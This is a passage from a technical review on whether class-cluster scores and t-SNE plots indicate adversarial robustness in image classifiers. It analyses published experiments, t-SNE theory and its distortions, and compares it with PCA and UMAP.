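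The centre ratio is harder to compare. For the baselines, Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues used the last layer's weight vectors as the class centres. Ordinary training doesn't require a weight vector to be as long as the features of its class, so the features can lie far from this "centre" even when they are tightly clustered. Adv-DPNP trains its features to lie on the weight vectors, which gives it an advantage on this score regardless of robustness. (The ratio for hypersphere embedding more than triples under attack, which may be a misprint, since it falls slightly on CIFAR-100.)

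The angles between class centres don't reliably indicate robustness either. On average, a class centre in Adv-DPNP is 95.3 degrees from its nearest neighbour, close to the maximum of 96.4 for ten equally spaced directions. The average is 82.2 degrees for the ordinary network and 73.9 for plain adversarial training. Adversarial training brought the nearest class centres closer together while raising robust accuracy from zero to 48.20%.

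Adv-DPNP's robustness seems real. Its accuracy falls by 4.5 points between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, almost exactly as much as with plain adversarial training, so there is no sign of unusual gradient masking. But the paper has no test without the separation terms, so the 0.98-point gain over plain adversarial training could come from those terms, from the TRADES term, from also training on unaltered images, or from chance.

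### Why attacked features say more, and what they repeat

Unlike a score on unaltered images, a score on attacked features partly reflects how far an attack can move them. This explains why only the attacked scores rank the ordinary network last. However, the attacked scores can also be little more than another way of measuring robust accuracy.

Suppose that two classes have collapsed onto centres a distance $D$ apart. An attack moves a share $p$ of each class onto the other centre and leaves the rest in place, so robust accuracy is $1 - p$. Each class now has a variance of $p(1-p)D^2$, and the new class means are $(1-2p)D$ apart. The normalised variance is therefore

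$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-2p)^2}.$$

The distance $D$ cancels, so the score depends only on the attack's success rate. The score is 0.14 at 90% robust accuracy and 1.31 at 70%. It is also 0.14 at 10% robust accuracy, because the classes have nearly swapped places and the score uses their new means.

Real features don't land exactly on the centres, so a real score contains more than this. For example, it may reflect how close the surviving images came to a boundary. It would be worth testing whether that helps to predict accuracy at a larger budget.

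A weak attack can also make the score misleading. Most of the MMC network's features, for example, would probably still have been in neat clusters after the cross-entropy attack that failed on it. A stronger attack doesn't necessarily disturb the clusters more, as Jin and colleagues found with LAFEAT. Computing the score also requires attacking every image, which already gives the robust accuracy for that attack and so removes the main practical reason for using a score.

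### Image corruptions and drifting embeddings

Two papers from 2026 connect cluster scores with other kinds of robustness, but neither tests adversarial examples. Lampel and colleagues tested their prototype method on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. These corruptions are not designed to fool a particular network, so they are usually a much easier test than adversarial examples.

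With an ordinary convolutional network, average accuracy on the corrupted images was 78.61% without the method and 79.58% with it. This gain of 0.97 points is smaller than the 1.22-point gap between the best and worst of the method's three training runs. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, accuracy on the corrupted images rose from 73.23% to 76.20%, but accuracy on clean images also rose by two points, so the share of clean accuracy that survived corruption rose only from 81.9% to 83.4%.

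No network in the paper has both a cluster score and a corruption result, because Lampel and colleagues computed the cluster scores on networks trained on CIFAR-100.

Sahoo and colleagues studied a simple classifier that detects toxic comments from a language model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the model computes for each text. They kept the classifier fixed and altered the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

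One study compared two language models. The one with better-separated embeddings had a silhouette score of 0.245 and lost 39.2% of its ROC-AUC under the largest drift. The other had a silhouette score of 0.198 and lost 41.2%. The comparison has only two data points, and the models also differ in size (0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters) and in whether they were trained to follow instructions. Both classifiers ended up near chance, so the small difference in ROC-AUC loss is weak evidence of which was more fragile.

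Sahoo and colleagues measured separability only on the original training embeddings, so their results don't show whether it changed when accuracy fell. Some kinds of drift have a predictable effect on separability. Rotating all the embeddings together preserves the distances between them, and therefore the silhouette, but a fixed classifier can fail completely because its boundary doesn't rotate with them. Adding independent noise to each embedding would instead blur the clusters and lower the silhouette.

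The drop itself is also open to doubt. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 as a change of about one degree. But they added it to each of 896 dimensions, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when every embedding shifts by the same small amount in the same direction. Such a shift changes all the classifier's scores almost equally, so it should barely affect their order or the ROC-AUC.

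### An experiment that could isolate separation

Adversarial training makes networks robust and also improves their cluster scores by keeping attacked features closer to their classes, so mixing ordinary and adversarially trained networks can by itself create a correlation between the two. On CIFAR-100, adding one ordinary network to the five robust ones raised the rank correlation for attacked features from 0.10 to 0.49.

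Accuracy on unaltered images is another possible common cause. A network that classifies more images correctly tends to have better clusters, and it also has more images that could survive an attack. Adv-DPNP has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it also has the highest ordinary accuracy of the robust networks. Of the images it gets right before the attack, 58.1% survive AutoAttack, compared with 60.2% for TRADES and 60.5% for MART. By this measure it falls from first to fourth of the five. (The measure is a little unfair to accurate networks, because the extra images they get right are probably the harder ones.)

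A better experiment would vary only the weight of the separation term, testing zero and several other values. If separation helps, robust accuracy should rise with the weight, at least up to a point. The experiment could also test a negative weight, which pulls the classes together and should therefore reduce robustness.

The separation term may also change ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. One could correct for this by saving each network at several stages of training and comparing versions with equal ordinary accuracy. But stopping at different times can itself affect robustness, so it would be safer to compare the whole curve of robust accuracy against ordinary accuracy for each weight on the separation term.

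The next requirement is to measure the feature map's local Lipschitz constant, which is how much the map stretches small changes near each test image. Yang and colleagues' search within the budget could be adapted to measure this. One would then divide each image's feature margin by this constant. If robust accuracy rises while the ratio doesn't, the term must be working in some other way, or the attack is failing.

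The attack therefore needs to suit the loss. The minimum would be AutoAttack and an adaptive attack like the one Tramèr and colleagues used on MMC. Each setting also needs several training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.54 points, as in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, it would take about six runs per setting to have a good chance of detecting a one-point effect, and about twenty for a half-point effect.

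Some existing experiments partly meet this standard. Park and colleagues kept the main settings fixed when they added their method to a strong training recipe, but they didn't vary the term's strength or measure the stretching.

3D-ANC tests a loss term that pulls features towards their class mean and away from the nearest other class. With a fixed last layer, adding the term changed average accuracy under attack by −6.4 points on PointNet, +1.1 on DGCNN and +0.9 on a point-cloud transformer. When the last layer could rotate during training, the changes were +4.8, +15.7 and +0.8 points respectively. The effect depends heavily on the rest of the system. All these figures come from the same five non-adaptive attacks.

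Lampel and colleagues come close to the training setup needed for the missing comparison. They trained the same networks with and without their pulling and pushing terms, using three runs for each. On CIFAR-100, the terms raised the vision transformer's ordinary accuracy from 66.58% to 71.06%, so a comparison of robustness would have to correct for accuracy. They also tuned the training settings separately. Running an adaptive attack on those networks and measuring the networks' stretching would supply much of the missing comparison for training without adversarial examples.

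## How t-SNE draws clusters and what it distorts

Papers on class separation often score the clusters and also plot them in two dimensions, usually with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the method. It takes points with many coordinates, such as the features of 10,000 images, and arranges them in the plane to keep near neighbours close together. Class labels normally determine only the colours of the points.

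### From distances to neighbour probabilities

Write $h_i = \phi(x_i)$ for the features of image $i$. The first step centres a normal distribution of width $\sigma_i$ on each $h_i$ and turns the distances to the other images into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\|h_i - h_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

A near neighbour gets a large share of the probability and a distant image gets almost none.

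The user doesn't choose the widths directly but sets one number for the whole plot, the *perplexity*:

$$\mathrm{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

If $k$ images share the probability equally and the rest get nothing, the perplexity is exactly $k$, so one can read perplexity as an effective number of neighbours. For each image, the program searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity. This width is smaller where images are more crowded. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities.

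The four points used earlier to compare cluster scores have class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 10 and 12. At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE sets the width for the point at 0 to about 5.5, which assigns about 77% of that point's probability to its only classmate and 23% to class B. Class B gets this share even though the classes are well separated, because a perplexity of 2 requires about two neighbours and the point has only one in its own class.

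The probabilities from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$ usually differ, so the method averages them over all $n$ images:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

The $p_{ij}$ for any one image add up to more than $1/(2n)$, so even an image far from all the others noticeably affects the plot.

### From probabilities to positions

Let $u_i$ be the position of image $i$ in the plane. Pairs of positions get probabilities too, but from a different formula:

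$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|u_i - u_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \|u_k - u_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

The function in the numerator is a Student t-distribution, the "t" in t-SNE. It falls off much more slowly with distance than a normal distribution.

Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the t-distribution for the plane because a plane has too little room to preserve the distances between points in many dimensions. Eleven points can all be equally far from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. The ten equally spaced class centres of a collapsed CIFAR-10 network therefore can't be drawn equally far apart. A plane also has too little area for all the points at a moderate distance from a given one. In an earlier version of the method, which used a normal distribution in both the original space and the plane, many weak attractions pulled the points together in the middle and closed the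 gaps between clusters.

The slow decay pushes moderately dissimilar points much further apart. For a pair to have half the greatest possible similarity, the two points must be 0.83 apart under the earlier formula, $e^{-d^2}$, and 1 apart under the new one. At one ten-thousandth of the greatest similarity, the distances are 3.0 and 100. So the wide empty spaces in a t-SNE plot come partly from the new formula.

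The positions should make the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$. The cost of a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Placing close neighbours far apart in the plot increases the t-SNE loss heavily, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small. Placing two distant images near each other has a much smaller effect, because a small $p_{ij}$ multiplies the logarithm. The loss therefore mostly reflects how well the plot keeps small neighbourhoods together.

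Gradient descent then moves the points to lower the cost. The gradient for one point is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_i} = 4\sum_{j \neq i}\frac{(p_{ij} - q_{ij})(u_i - u_j)}{1 + \|u_i - u_j\|^2}.$$

Each pair of points acts as if joined by a spring, which pulls them together if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and pushes them apart if $p_{ij}$ is smaller.

t-SNE can preserve neighbourhoods very well. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted 6,000 handwritten digits, using neighbour information from all 60,000 in the collection. Classifying each digit by its nearest neighbour gave an error of 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the two plot coordinates.

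### The random start and early exaggeration

The points start at random positions very close together, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction. The objective function has many local minima, so different starts can lead to different plots. Two runs that find the same arrangement may still differ by a rotation or reflection, because the objective function depends only on the distances between points.

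t-SNE's initial layout can also tangle the data in a way that later steps can't undo. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) ran a standard implementation on points along a simple line in three dimensions. The plot crossed over itself instead of showing a line.

*Early exaggeration* reduces this problem by multiplying every $p_{ij}$ by a constant at the start of the run. This strengthens the attraction but not the repulsion, so neighbours contract into tight clumps with empty space between them. The clumps can then move past one another more easily. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and a later standard implementation uses 12 for the first 250.

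Using the same trick at the end of a run makes the clusters look tighter. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) used a factor of 12 during the last 250 of 1,000 steps when plotting a million digits. The clusters contracted and became easier to tell apart, although the data were the same.

### Why sizes and gaps are unreliable

The plot depends on the features only through the $p_{ij}$, so any change that leaves them alone leaves the plot alone. If one multiplies all the features by 10, every distance grows by a factor of 10. The search for the right perplexity then returns widths ten times as large, and the factor cancels:

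$$\frac{\|10h_i - 10h_j\|^2}{2(10\sigma_i)^2} = \frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

This makes t-SNE, like the silhouette, insensitive to overall scale. It can also be insensitive to the scale of each cluster separately. Suppose that two clusters are so far apart that the probabilities between them are practically zero. Expanding one cluster tenfold makes its widths ten times larger but leaves its probabilities unchanged, as long as those between the clusters stay practically zero. t-SNE can therefore draw a compact class and a diffuse one at the same size.

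In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson apply t-SNE to two round clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two look about equally large in the plots. The original data were already two-dimensional, so the loss of dimensions can't explain this.

The gap between clusters has the same problem. If the probabilities between two clusters are already zero, doubling the distance between them in the original feature space doesn't change the plot. The clusters then only repel each other, so they keep drifting apart for as long as the program runs, and the width of the gap in the finished plot depends partly on when the program stops.

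A t-SNE plot can show some information about the distances between clusters if the perplexity is high enough. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters of 50 points, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. The clusters looked equally far apart at low perplexities, but a perplexity of 50 showed the true arrangement fairly well. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried, from 2 to 100, showed it.

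This is probably because each point in the small clusters has only 49 neighbours in its own cluster. At a perplexity of 50, its width has to grow until other clusters get some of the probability, as with the four points. In the larger clusters, each point has 199 such neighbours, which is enough for every setting they tried. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so at the common perplexity of 30, a plot of well-separated classes probably shows almost nothing about how far apart the classes are.

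### Clusters that appear in random noise

A low perplexity can also make t-SNE show groups that aren't in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled 500 points from a single normal distribution in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters. The plot showed what they call dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2 and an evenly spread cloud at 30.

At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE strongly attracts each point to only about two others. Small groups of points that are neighbours by chance contract and push other groups away. A larger perplexity links these groups, so they merge.

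Perplexity can also affect how much the plot varies between runs. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop that crosses over itself in three dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different ways. At 50, all five plots were the same apart from rotations and reflections. Plotting the same features at several perplexities, and several times at each, is an easy way to catch both faults.

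### When separated clusters are certain to appear

Two theorems support the ordinary use of t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger's concerns the early exaggeration phase and has three conditions:

- Every two points in a cluster must have a large enough $p_{ij}$, at least $1/(10nm)$ for a cluster of $m$ points. This is roughly a tenth of what each would get if a point shared its probability equally among its cluster.
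- The exaggeration factor and the step size must suit each other and the data.
- All the points must start in a small square around the origin.

The drawn cluster then shrinks exponentially fast until it reaches a small final size. That size depends on how much probability the cluster's points assign to points in other clusters, so better-separated data produce tighter drawn clusters. The theorem doesn't rule out two clusters landing on the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger argue that a random start makes this extremely unlikely, but they don't prove it.

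*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) closed this gap under different conditions. Each cluster must be at least a tenth of the average size. Clusters must also be roughly round. Here, this means that no two points in a cluster are much closer than the cluster's typical distance, and each point lies within that distance of at least 51% of its cluster. Points from different clusters must be further apart than the typical distance, by an amount that grows with the logarithm of $n$. With high probability, t-SNE then separates every cluster, so that two points in the same cluster are at most half as far from each other as from any point outside it.

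Spherical Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions meet these conditions if their centres are about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. The typical distance from a point to its own centre is $\sqrt{d}$. For 512 features, these distances are about 4.8 and 22.6. So clear islands in a t-SNE plot can come from clusters whose centres are much closer together than the clusters are wide.

Arora and colleagues also consider two normal clusters with the same centre, one of them between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. They prove that, with high probability, t-SNE draws most of the narrower cluster as a separate group, even though a nearest-centre rule could not tell the two apart.

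Both theorems lead from clustered data to a clustered plot. They can't tell someone who has only the plot how strongly clustered the data were. They also cover settings that few people use. As *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) points out, Linderman and Steinerberger's analysis has an exaggeration factor that grows in proportion to the number of points, and most of the other theory also departs from standard practice. (Linderman and Steinerberger say that the usual factor of 12 and step size of 200 still meet their second condition for up to roughly 20,000 points.)

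*t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) checked how often real data satisfy the conditions. In a set of 10,000 handwritten digits at a perplexity of 30, about 46% of the pairs within a class had a $p_{ij}$ too small for Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem. This is expected because most of a point's probability goes to around 30 neighbours, while the theorem requires a minimum for every member of the class. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed on all nine datasets tested.

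t-SNE can still work when the data break a condition, and its plots of handwritten digits are among its best-known successes. But the theorems don't apply to those plots. The check also used mostly raw measurements, and the features of a trained classifier may come closer to meeting the conditions.

### Nearly equal distances drawn as clear clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, start from the plot instead and ask what it reveals about the data. Their main argument uses a second change that leaves every $p_{ij}$ alone. If one adds the same constant $c$ to the *squared* distance between every two points, then

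$$\frac{e^{-(\|h_i - h_j\|^2 + c)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(\|h_i - h_k\|^2 + c)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|h_i - h_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}},$$

because the factor $e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator.

Such data always exist, because one can give each point its own extra dimension and move it a distance $\sqrt{c/2}$ along that dimension. This adds $c/2 + c/2 = c$ to the squared distance between any two points. For the points at 0, 2, 10 and 12 with $c = 10{,}000$, all the distances then lie between 100.02 and 100.72. The silhouette score falls from 0.80 to about 0.005, but t-SNE produces the same plots.

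Bergam and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. For any dataset with a silhouette score $S$ for some division into clusters of at least two points, and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with a score of $\varepsilon S$ that gives exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. A "possible plot" is any arrangement where the gradient of t-SNE's loss is zero, which includes every local minimum. They also give an example plot with two perfectly tight clusters that could come from data with any silhouette score strictly between 0 and 1.

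An impostor dataset was built to imitate a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells with 50 features each. The t-SNE plots of the two were hard to tell apart, although the distances between points in the impostor were nearly equal.

The theorem allows the data to have $n - 1$ dimensions, one fewer than the number of points. A network with 512 features and 10,000 test images has too few dimensions for the exact construction. Something similar can still happen, because independent noise in many features adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues plotted two normal clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the dimension grew, but the plots hardly changed.

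Whether this counts as exaggeration depends on what the plot is meant to show. In the four-point example, the false data keep the original coordinates, and the plane halfway between the classes still separates them with the same margin. The false data are therefore still clustered in the sense that matters to a linear classifier. Bergam and colleagues suggest that ignoring a constant may usefully filter out high-dimensional noise. But the plot misleads a reader who takes tight clusters to mean that points in the same class are much closer to each other than to points in other classes.

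Their second theorem shows that t-SNE can be unstable. For any two possible t-SNE plots of $n$ points, however different, and any small tolerance, there are two datasets whose squared distances all agree to within that tolerance, one of which can produce the first plot and the other the second. The proof takes a dataset that produces each plot, shrinks it, and adds a constant to its squared distances, so that the points in both datasets become almost equally distant. In an experiment with 200 points at nearly equal distances, perturbations of at most 1% gave strikingly different plots. This instability matters for data where all the distances are similar, and much less for tight, well-separated clusters.

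### How one added point can hide two clusters

t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of all the others, the two clusters merged in the plot.

In high dimensions, the overall mean can be closer to every point than any other point is. Let $D$ be the distance between the two cluster centres and $v$ the average squared distance of a point from its own centre. The squared distance between two points in the same cluster is about $2v$, while the squared distance from a point to the overall mean is about $v + D^2/4$. If $v$ is larger than $D^2/4$, a point added at the mean becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every point. It takes probability away from the real neighbours, and t-SNE draws both clusters around it.

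In an extreme case, Bergam and colleagues prove that a dataset with clusters and one without can have exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. In one dataset, all the points are equally far apart, so the silhouette is zero. In the other, squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 3 between them, which gives a silhouette of 0.42. The possible plots are identical once each dataset's mean is added to it as an extra point. The theorem applies only at a perplexity of 1, where t-SNE assigns all of each point's probability to its nearest neighbour, and nobody would normally use that setting. Experiments on datasets of up to 5,000 points suggest that the distortion can be similar at ordinary perplexities.

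On 2,225 news articles with 1,024 features each, one added point was not enough to have this effect, but adding 220 points that linked different topics roughly halved the plot's silhouette score. By the inequality above, this is mainly a risk for clusters that are wide relative to the distance between them. In a collapsed network, $v$ is close to zero, so an added mean would not be the nearest neighbour of any image.

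### Outliers drawn next to clusters

Another theorem limits how far t-SNE can place a single point from the rest. Bergam and colleagues divide the width of the empty strip between that point and all the others by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if that diameter is less than 1). In any t-SNE plot of a large dataset, this ratio is at most about 3.3, even if it was a million in the original data. In their experiments it rarely went above 0.2.

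t-SNE can draw outliers close to other points because it gives each point a total probability of at least $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of points. However far away a point is, the width of its Gaussian kernel grows until it has the required number of neighbours, which then attract it. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the normal transactions, although the frauds were outliers in the original data. An image whose features lie far from every class could likewise appear at the edge of a class's cluster.

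### A better cost with a worse picture

Bad t-SNE plots could come from bad optimisation, because the cost function has many local minima. Yang, Chen and Corander tested this on five large datasets with strong clusters. They identified the clusters from the neighbour probabilities, because sorting the points by cluster arranged the large probabilities in blocks. t-SNE drew each of three datasets as a single diamond with many small fragments, another as a ball and the last as a tangle.

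For the three smallest datasets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two other optimisation methods. One of these methods reached a lower t-SNE loss than the standard program on all three datasets, but the main clusters were still not visible. They then computed the t-SNE loss of plots from a different plotting method, which showed the clusters clearly. The loss was higher for these plots than for the t-SNE plots on all three datasets, so the fragmented t-SNE plots were better by t-SNE's own measure.

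An overlapping group, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), introduced the other method in *Stochastic Cluster Embedding*. They attribute the failure to the cost function, which favours matching small neighbourhoods but needn't favour large groups. Arranging a few neighbours more accurately in each of a thousand fragments can lower the cost, even if it breaks up a cluster.

The group was promoting its own method, so its choice of datasets may not be typical, and it judged the pictures mostly by eye. All five datasets had at least 58,000 points, beyond the range where Linderman and Steinerberger's second condition holds for the usual settings. Keeping the exaggeration on for the whole run didn't help either. Still, three cases are enough to show that a lower t-SNE loss doesn't guarantee a better view of the clusters.

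### What PCA and UMAP do differently

*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, finds the directions along which the features vary most and projects every point onto the first two. It applies the same projection to every point, without adaptive widths or a random start. The projection never increases the distance between two points, so groups that are apart in a PCA plot are at least as far apart in feature space. t-SNE doesn't guarantee this.

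PCA, however, often merges real clusters. Arora and colleagues generated ten normally distributed clusters with centres half a radius apart, and PCA showed them as one uniform mass, while t-SNE showed separate groups. The ten equally spaced class centres of a collapsed network vary equally in nine directions, so a two-dimensional PCA plot can capture only two ninths of the scatter between them.

PCA has part of the same problem when distances are nearly equal. Adding a constant to every squared distance stretches the plot along each axis but keeps the points in the same order, so two clusters that were visible before remain visible. But PCA also reports what share of the total variance the two axes capture. In the altered data that share is tiny, so the reader can tell that the plot leaves out nearly all of the variance.

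UMAP works more like t-SNE. It also adapts its distance scale to the surroundings of each point, so its plots also fail to show overall scale and differences in density. Bergam and colleagues found that it drew much the same clusters for the blood cells and their impostor, though in different places. It was also extremely unstable on nearly equidistant points. In *Stochastic Cluster Embedding*, it failed to show the clusters well in at least one of the six test datasets.

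| | t-SNE | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features multiplied by 10 | same plot | plot ten times larger | same plot |
| Dense and sparse clusters | similar sizes | true sizes along the two axes | similar sizes |
| Nearly equal distances | can show clear clusters | can show clusters, with a low share of variance | can show clear clusters |
| One point added at the mean | can merge clusters | hardly any change | weaker effect than in t-SNE |
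| Distant outliers | often at the edge of a cluster | usually far away | often inside a cluster |

PCA isn't always better than t-SNE for data with outliers. When Bergam and colleagues added 100 outliers to two normal clusters, the outliers determined the directions of greatest variance and dominated the PCA plot, while t-SNE still showed the two clusters.

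## Reading cluster plots as evidence of robustness

Papers on adversarial robustness often use cluster plots to support claims about a whole classifier. Three published examples avoid the most obvious mistake by plotting attacked images as well as clean ones, but none of them shows how a classifier would do against a stronger attack.

### One attacked image that stays in its class

The opening figure of Mustafa and colleagues' paper plots class clusters in two dimensions for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ordinary training and with their prototype conformity loss. It also marks a clean image and the same image after a PGD attack. With their loss, the attacked image stays among the features of its own class. They conclude that the features are "well separated and hard to penetrate".

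The networks in the experiments have 64 features before the last layer for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10, and the paper doesn't explain how it got the two dimensions in the figure. The figure may show a projection of the features onto a plane, or it may show a special network trained with only two features, which would be a different network from the one tested.

The paper's own results show that the marked image isn't typical either. Under PGD, the network without adversarial training kept 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 19.9% on MNIST, so the attack moved most images into another class. An image that is still classified correctly is easy to find, though, because at 27.2% accuracy a random sample of five has about an 80% chance of including at least one.

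The retest by Croce and Hein shows how much a cluster plot of attacked images depends on the attack. On the public copy of the CIFAR-10 network, ordinary PGD with the original step size, five restarts and 100 steps instead of ten left 17.04% accuracy. A step size of twice the budget left 4.39%, and AutoAttack left 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. The clean clusters are identical in all these tests. The figure may have been accurate for the attack that Mustafa and colleagues used, but a stronger attack could move the point for almost any test image into the wrong cluster.

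### A thousand attacked deer

Mao and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of deer and used t-SNE to plot them alongside 500 clean ones. They coloured each attacked image by the wrong class the network assigned to it and showed the clean images in grey. They did this for an undefended network and three robust ones, trained with plain adversarial training, adversarial logit pairing (which also penalises differences between the logits of an image and its attacked version) and their own triplet loss.

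In the undefended network, the attacked deer form separate clusters, one for each wrong class. The clusters are less distinct with adversarial training and logit pairing, and the triplet network groups all the deer together. Mao and colleagues infer that the undefended network is easy to fool, and that clustering the attacked deer with the clean ones improves robustness.

Both conclusions are true of these networks, since the undefended one had zero accuracy under PGD and the triplet network kept a modest advantage under AutoAttack. But the plot is weak evidence for them. The single cloud in the triplet panel contains deer that the network assigned to different wrong classes, so decision boundaries run through it, and t-SNE doesn't show them. An attacked image can therefore appear among the deer in the plot and still be misclassified.

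It is also unclear how many of the 1,000 attacked deer images fooled each network. The caption describes them as misclassified, but at the usual budget the robust networks classify about half of all attacked images correctly. Either the attack had a larger budget, or the plot includes attacked images that the networks classified correctly. In the second case, a more robust network will have more attacked deer near the clean ones partly because it classified more of them correctly.

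Mao and colleagues also measured this effect in the full feature space. They divided the average distance from attacked images to clean images of their true class by the average distance among those clean images. A ratio of 1 means that the attacked images are no further from their class than its clean members are from each other. Accuracies are in per cent under PGD with a single start, and the budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST:

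| | Undefended | Adversarial training | Logit pairing | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distance ratio | 3.604 | 1.342 | 2.313 | 1.191 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 0 | 45.72 | 48.50 | 51.59 |
| MNIST, distance ratio | 2.159 | 1.042 | 1.068 | 1.072 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 0 | 94.82 | 95.06 | 96.96 |

The ratio matches the largest contrast in the plot, between the undefended network and the triplet network, but it doesn't reliably rank the robust networks. On CIFAR-10, logit pairing has a much worse ratio than plain adversarial training but higher accuracy. The accuracy may be the misleading number, because Mao and colleagues note that logit pairing distorts the loss, which can weaken PGD. On MNIST, the three robust networks rank in the reverse order by ratio and by accuracy, although the differences are small.

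### Following an attack through the layers

*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) studied two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, a wide residual network with 28 convolutional layers and a network with ten convolutional layers designed by evolutionary search. Their accuracies on clean images were 94.84% and 93.68%, but three gradient attacks from AutoAttack reduced both to nearly zero. In the last layer's t-SNE plot, the clean images still formed clusters by class, while the attacked images formed clusters of mixed true classes.

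To see where the damage began, Valentim and colleagues plotted clean and attacked images together at each of many layers, with nearly 10,000 points per plot. They then computed how many attacked images stayed close to their clean versions. If $u_i$ is the position of clean image $i$ in the plot, $u'_i$ the position of its attacked version and $y_i$ its class, the measure is the share of the $n$ pairs for which

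$$\|u_i - u'_i\| < \min_{j:\,y_j \neq y_i}\|u_i - u_j\|.$$

A clean image and its attacked version count as an overlapping pair if the attack moved the image by less than its distance to the nearest clean image of another class. For example, if a clean cat image lies 3 units from the nearest clean dog image and no other class is closer, the pair overlaps if the attack moved the cat image by less than 3 units. The measure is 1 if all pairs overlap and 0 if none do.

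The measure was close to 1 in the early layers of both networks. In the wide network, it fell to almost zero within the last of three groups of layers. It fell sooner when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 than when the whole change was limited to a straight-line (L2) distance of 0.5. Under the L2 limit, it fell below 0.4 at the wide network's 23rd convolution and stayed there, while in the evolved network it fell that low only at the last convolution. Valentim and colleagues conclude that more of the wide network's layers learn fragile features. However, both networks had almost no robust accuracy, so the difference between their curves doesn't show which is safer to use.

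As with the early layers Su and colleagues measured, a high value doesn't mean a layer could resist an attack aimed at it.

t-SNE's distortions also affect the measure because it uses distances in the plot. In one case, the evolved network's value dropped sharply at an early convolution and then returned to nearly 1. Later layers may have brought the pairs back together, or the drop may have come from the plot. One could find out by replacing $u_i$ with the layer's full features, since the definition doesn't require a plot. The general pattern is probably real, because Cianfarani and colleagues, cited by Valentim and colleagues, compared representations without plotting them and also found that clean and attacked images were similar in early layers and very different in the last. The details may be particular to these two networks, though, since Valentim and colleagues tried to retrain the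 models and couldn't reproduce their results for the wide network.

### From the plot to the claim

To conclude from a cluster plot that a classifier is hard to fool, a reader has to make five inferences: from the two-dimensional plot to the feature space, from clean images to attacked ones, from one attack to the worst case, from distances between features to distances between images, and from the plotted images to the whole test set. Any of these can fail while the others hold.

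Gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot are a poor guide to gaps between the features themselves. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that published analyses commonly interpret the distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve them. *Beckman Defense* (2023) avoids this distortion by using a network with only two features to illustrate its defence, which transforms images before classifying them. But that network was deliberately weak, with 51% accuracy on MNIST, where ordinary networks reach about 99%. The paper explains that the effect is hard to see in higher dimensions, which is a reason to doubt that the figure represents a useful classifier.

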